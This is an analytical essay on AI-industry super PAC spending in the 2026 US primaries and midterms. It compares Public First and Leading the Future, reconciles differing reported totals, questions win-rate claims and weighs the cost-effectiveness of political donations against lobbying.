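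A win might also have changed less than the spending suggested. Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores, according to Rogelberg. That description seems a little generous, since the commitments Transformer lists, such as a moratorium on building data centres, are mostly about other harms. But Public First was still spending money to influence a choice between two Democrats who both wanted to regulate AI. The writer Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would probably have little effect on AI law in the next couple of years.

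### Why the reported totals differ

Press accounts of the money behind Bores range from $11 million to $19 million. Most of the difference comes from the date and from which groups each account includes.

| Amount for Bores | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $3.9 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First's Democratic arm, in its report of 10 June |
| About $11 million | West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* | Public First, around the time of the primary |
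| More than $13 million | Transformer | The Democratic arm, just after the primary |
| $15.03 million | Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) | The Democratic arm, from federal records to 1 December |
| More than $19 million | Transformer and Rogelberg | All pro-safety super PACs |

The $19 million includes $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, which AI workers backed. Neither group belongs to Public First. Rogelberg adds Leading the Future's $8 million to reach $27 million. The headline calls this a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company paid for the advertising directly.

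The $13 million and $15 million figures for the Democratic arm differ by nearly $2 million. Late or corrected filings could explain the gap. The Federal Election Commission wrote to the committee on 1 July with questions about its pre-primary report, and the committee answered in August (Jobs and Democracy PAC, *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)*, 2026). The December figure is the best to use because it includes the most filings.

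Most of the network lies outside the committee called Public First. Public First's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) lists receipts of just $4.9 million for the first half of the year. The committee also passed $4.05 million to the Democratic arm, so adding up receipts across the network counts some dollars twice.

### The November results

Both networks claimed success in November:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
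|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which got the first total from Public First itself. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. The networks' totals add up to $117 million, but AI super PACs spent only $79 million on House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). The networks' own totals can include state races, staff and issue advertising. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

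Public First's winners include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. They will bring expertise that few members of Congress have, but nobody has shown that either needed the network's help to win. Federal records show that the network's Democratic arm spent $599,445 against Rutinel's Republican opponent, Gabe Evans, and nothing on Wiener's race. Any help Wiener got came from another part of the network. The Democratic arm spent 81% of its candidate money on Bores.

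### Why win rates don't measure influence

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning, and raises each chance by a tenth of a percentage point. About 39 will win, but the group will have added only 0.04 of a seat. Suppose another group supports ten candidates who each have a 40% chance, and raises each chance to 50%. About five will win, which is a worse record, but the group will have added one seat, 25 times as much as the first group.

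White's *Election results* covers $133.8 million that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in earlier primaries for 88 of the seats on November's ballot. The groups got what they wanted in 80 of those seats, or 91%. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, a race counts as a success if the supported candidate won or the opposed one lost. Only 72% of the money went to the winning side, because the groups spent most where they were least sure of winning. Neither percentage accounts for who would have won without the money.

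A better measure would start with close races. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina led her primary by just over 1,000 votes after Public First spent $1.6 million on her, as Axios reported in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). That spending could easily have decided the race, and Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission. But her challenger, a progressive, might also have voted for strict AI rules.

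The industry had a similar opportunity in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the industry's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting a candidate named Gober, who won a crowded primary. That large share doesn't prove the advertising had an effect either, though advertising probably helps unknown candidates in low-turnout primaries the most.

Comparing results with forecasts would help, but even this is difficult for 2026 because the polls were off. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026) cautions readers about the good record of his own recommended candidates, since the country voted slightly over four points more Democratic than public polls suggested. A donor who backed Democrats in close races would seem to have beaten the odds even if the money had no effect. It would be fairer to compare each candidate with others from the same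 party, in similar seats, whom neither network supported.

Winning the seat is also only the first step towards a law. Leading the Future's candidates don't all share its aims. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. To measure the money's effect on legislation, researchers would need to check whether members who received it vote differently on AI bills from similar members who didn't, and whether recipients get seats on the committees that write those bills. They would also need to record what each member believed before the money arrived, since both networks prefer to fund people who already agree with them.

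### Money against public opinion

The industry's spending had to overcome a large shift in public opinion against AI. By election day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll. In the same week, Stan reported that voters had rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

AI looked much less important in earlier surveys. Rogelberg cites one from before the June primary in which more than 6,000 respondents ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% of respondents in the exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their vote. Opinion probably moved, because a summer of AI break-ins came between the two surveys, but they also asked different questions. A voter can say that AI matters a great deal when asked about it directly and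 still rank 28 other issues above it.

The industry's spending may have added to its problem by drawing attention to a subject on which most people disagreed with Leading the Future. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says that the money itself made AI more visible to voters.

It's hard to separate any of this from the Democratic wave. Democrats gained Senate seats in five states that Trump had won by double digits in 2024, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives' Biggest Night in a Generation*. One was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Carson told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (*Dems made Big Tech a foil*) that her defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Carson leads Public First and has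 an interest in that reading, and Republicans were losing safe seats for many reasons that night.

The ballot measures are better evidence of voters' opinions because no party's name appears beside them, but they don't show what voters think of rules for frontier developers.

Both networks had mostly withdrawn by then. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. His analysis came out five days before the vote, and the true share is probably a little higher, because the money for Graham alone was 6% of the final $79 million. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have judged that a million dollars has more influence in a primary than in a general election where the parties are spending far more.

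We can therefore learn very little from November's results about what AI money can do in a close general election. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026), and it chose to leave just over $20 million unspent.

Public opinion also produced some of the results that Public First was spending money to get. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than the industry's money. If he's right, each extra dollar of pro-safety election spending became less valuable during 2026. But a new member who won by opposing data centres may still need help drafting an audit law, and lobbying groups provide that help more cheaply than super PACs.

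### Hidden donors and a conflicted funder

A super PAC has to name its donors, but a 501(c)(4) can give money to a super PAC without naming its own. The network campaigns for AI companies to be transparent, but won't name the donors to its 501(c)(4), Public First Action. Public First Action had given the network's super PACs at least $5.5 million when Transformer criticised the arrangement. By the end of September it had given $15.4 million to the Democratic arm alone, about three-quarters of what that arm raised.

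Leading the Future discloses more, since it names the donors to its super PACs, but it also funds a 501(c)(4) that doesn't name its other donors. Brockman donates as an individual, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections.

Public First Action's only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave it $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. If the group has kept to this, the $15.4 million came from other donors. Anthropic's gift can still free up more of their money for elections by paying for staff, polling and issue advertising. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

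The rules that Public First wants would bind Anthropic, the company it relies on. They may still be good rules, and Anthropic has supported laws that impose costs on it. But Public First has a reason to prefer duties that Anthropic can already meet, such as publishing a safety framework, and to avoid asking for a power to halt Anthropic's training. Advocates with more ambitious asks should be especially wary of counting Public First's budget as support for those asks.

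Anthropic's involvement also gave opponents an easy line of attack. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) describes how Leading the Future ran advertisements about the support Bores had from rival super PACs and used the "dark money" behind him as an argument against him. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either, treating the safety campaign as one company's interest against another's. A group of volunteers would be harder to dismiss that way.

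Big spending can also keep AI out of the debate. The Texas Tribune found that candidates the industry supported tended to mention AI on their websites, but the advertisements it paid for were often about something else. Fortune (2026) reported that industry groups used television and fliers in much the same way in the Illinois primaries in March, and often lost. A politician who wins on other subjects has made voters no promise about AI.

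The threat of attack may silence other politicians altogether. Kovacevich thinks both networks spend partly to send a signal, with Leading the Future warning politicians that it will punish anyone who regulates without the industry's input, and Public First promising to support those who do. A cautious legislator could respond by avoiding the issue, though silence may be riskier after November than it was before.

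### The case for spending anyway

Public First's best argument is that its opponents' spending is offset only if somebody matches it. In the formula, spending $8 million against an opponent's $8 million gives a 50% chance of winning, while spending nothing gives no chance. Real candidates with no outside support do sometimes win, so the argument holds in a weaker form. WYSU (2026) reports that Public First's spokesman described an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy", and that Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". More opposing money may be coming, since another pro-industry group, Innovation Council Action, has pledged around $100 million (The Next Web, 2026).

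This argument is stronger for matching an opponent's spending than for exceeding it. Against an opponent spending $8 million, the first $8 million raises the chance of success under the formula by 50 percentage points, and the next $7 million adds only 15.

Public First can also point to the funding its rival lost after the New York race. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Winning the fight may thus have cost Leading the Future more than three times what it spent on it. But the employees were reacting to the attack on Bores, and they might have objected just as much if Public First had spent $5 million defending him.

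Even when opponents match its spending, the industry keeps the advantage of only having to block bills. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Public First therefore has to use its money to win over Republicans as well as elect Democrats, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost.

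Some donors still believe that political gifts are the best use of their money. In October 2025, the forum user Eevee (2025) asked in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* which lobbying groups most needed funds. Zach Stein-Perlman, who said he understood some of the field fairly well, recommended AI Policy Network and Secure AI Project. He added that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed "5x as impactful as the best c4s", and invited US donors with at least $20,000 to write to him privately.

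He gave no calculation, so others can't check his estimate. He may have had good private information about particular candidates. But the figure describes the best opportunities he knew of, which may have been direct gifts to campaigns, so we can't infer from it what an average dollar to a super PAC achieves. The law also limits direct gifts to small amounts, so a donor can't put millions into them. Employees of AI companies gave just over $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign.

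The estimate was also made before most of the money was spent. In the formula, another $1 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by 17 percentage points when each side has spent $1 million, but by only 1.4 points when the candidate's side has spent $15 million and the other side $8 million. If a political gift did five times as much good as a gift to the best 501(c)(4) at the first stage, it would do less than half as much good as that gift at the second. The $15 million that Public First spent on Bores would have run CAIP for more than nine years, and it is about three-quarters of one estimate of annual spending on direct AI safety advocacy. Some of those donors would never have funded lobbying, but those who would have probably did more good by giving to Bores in November 2025 than in June 2026.
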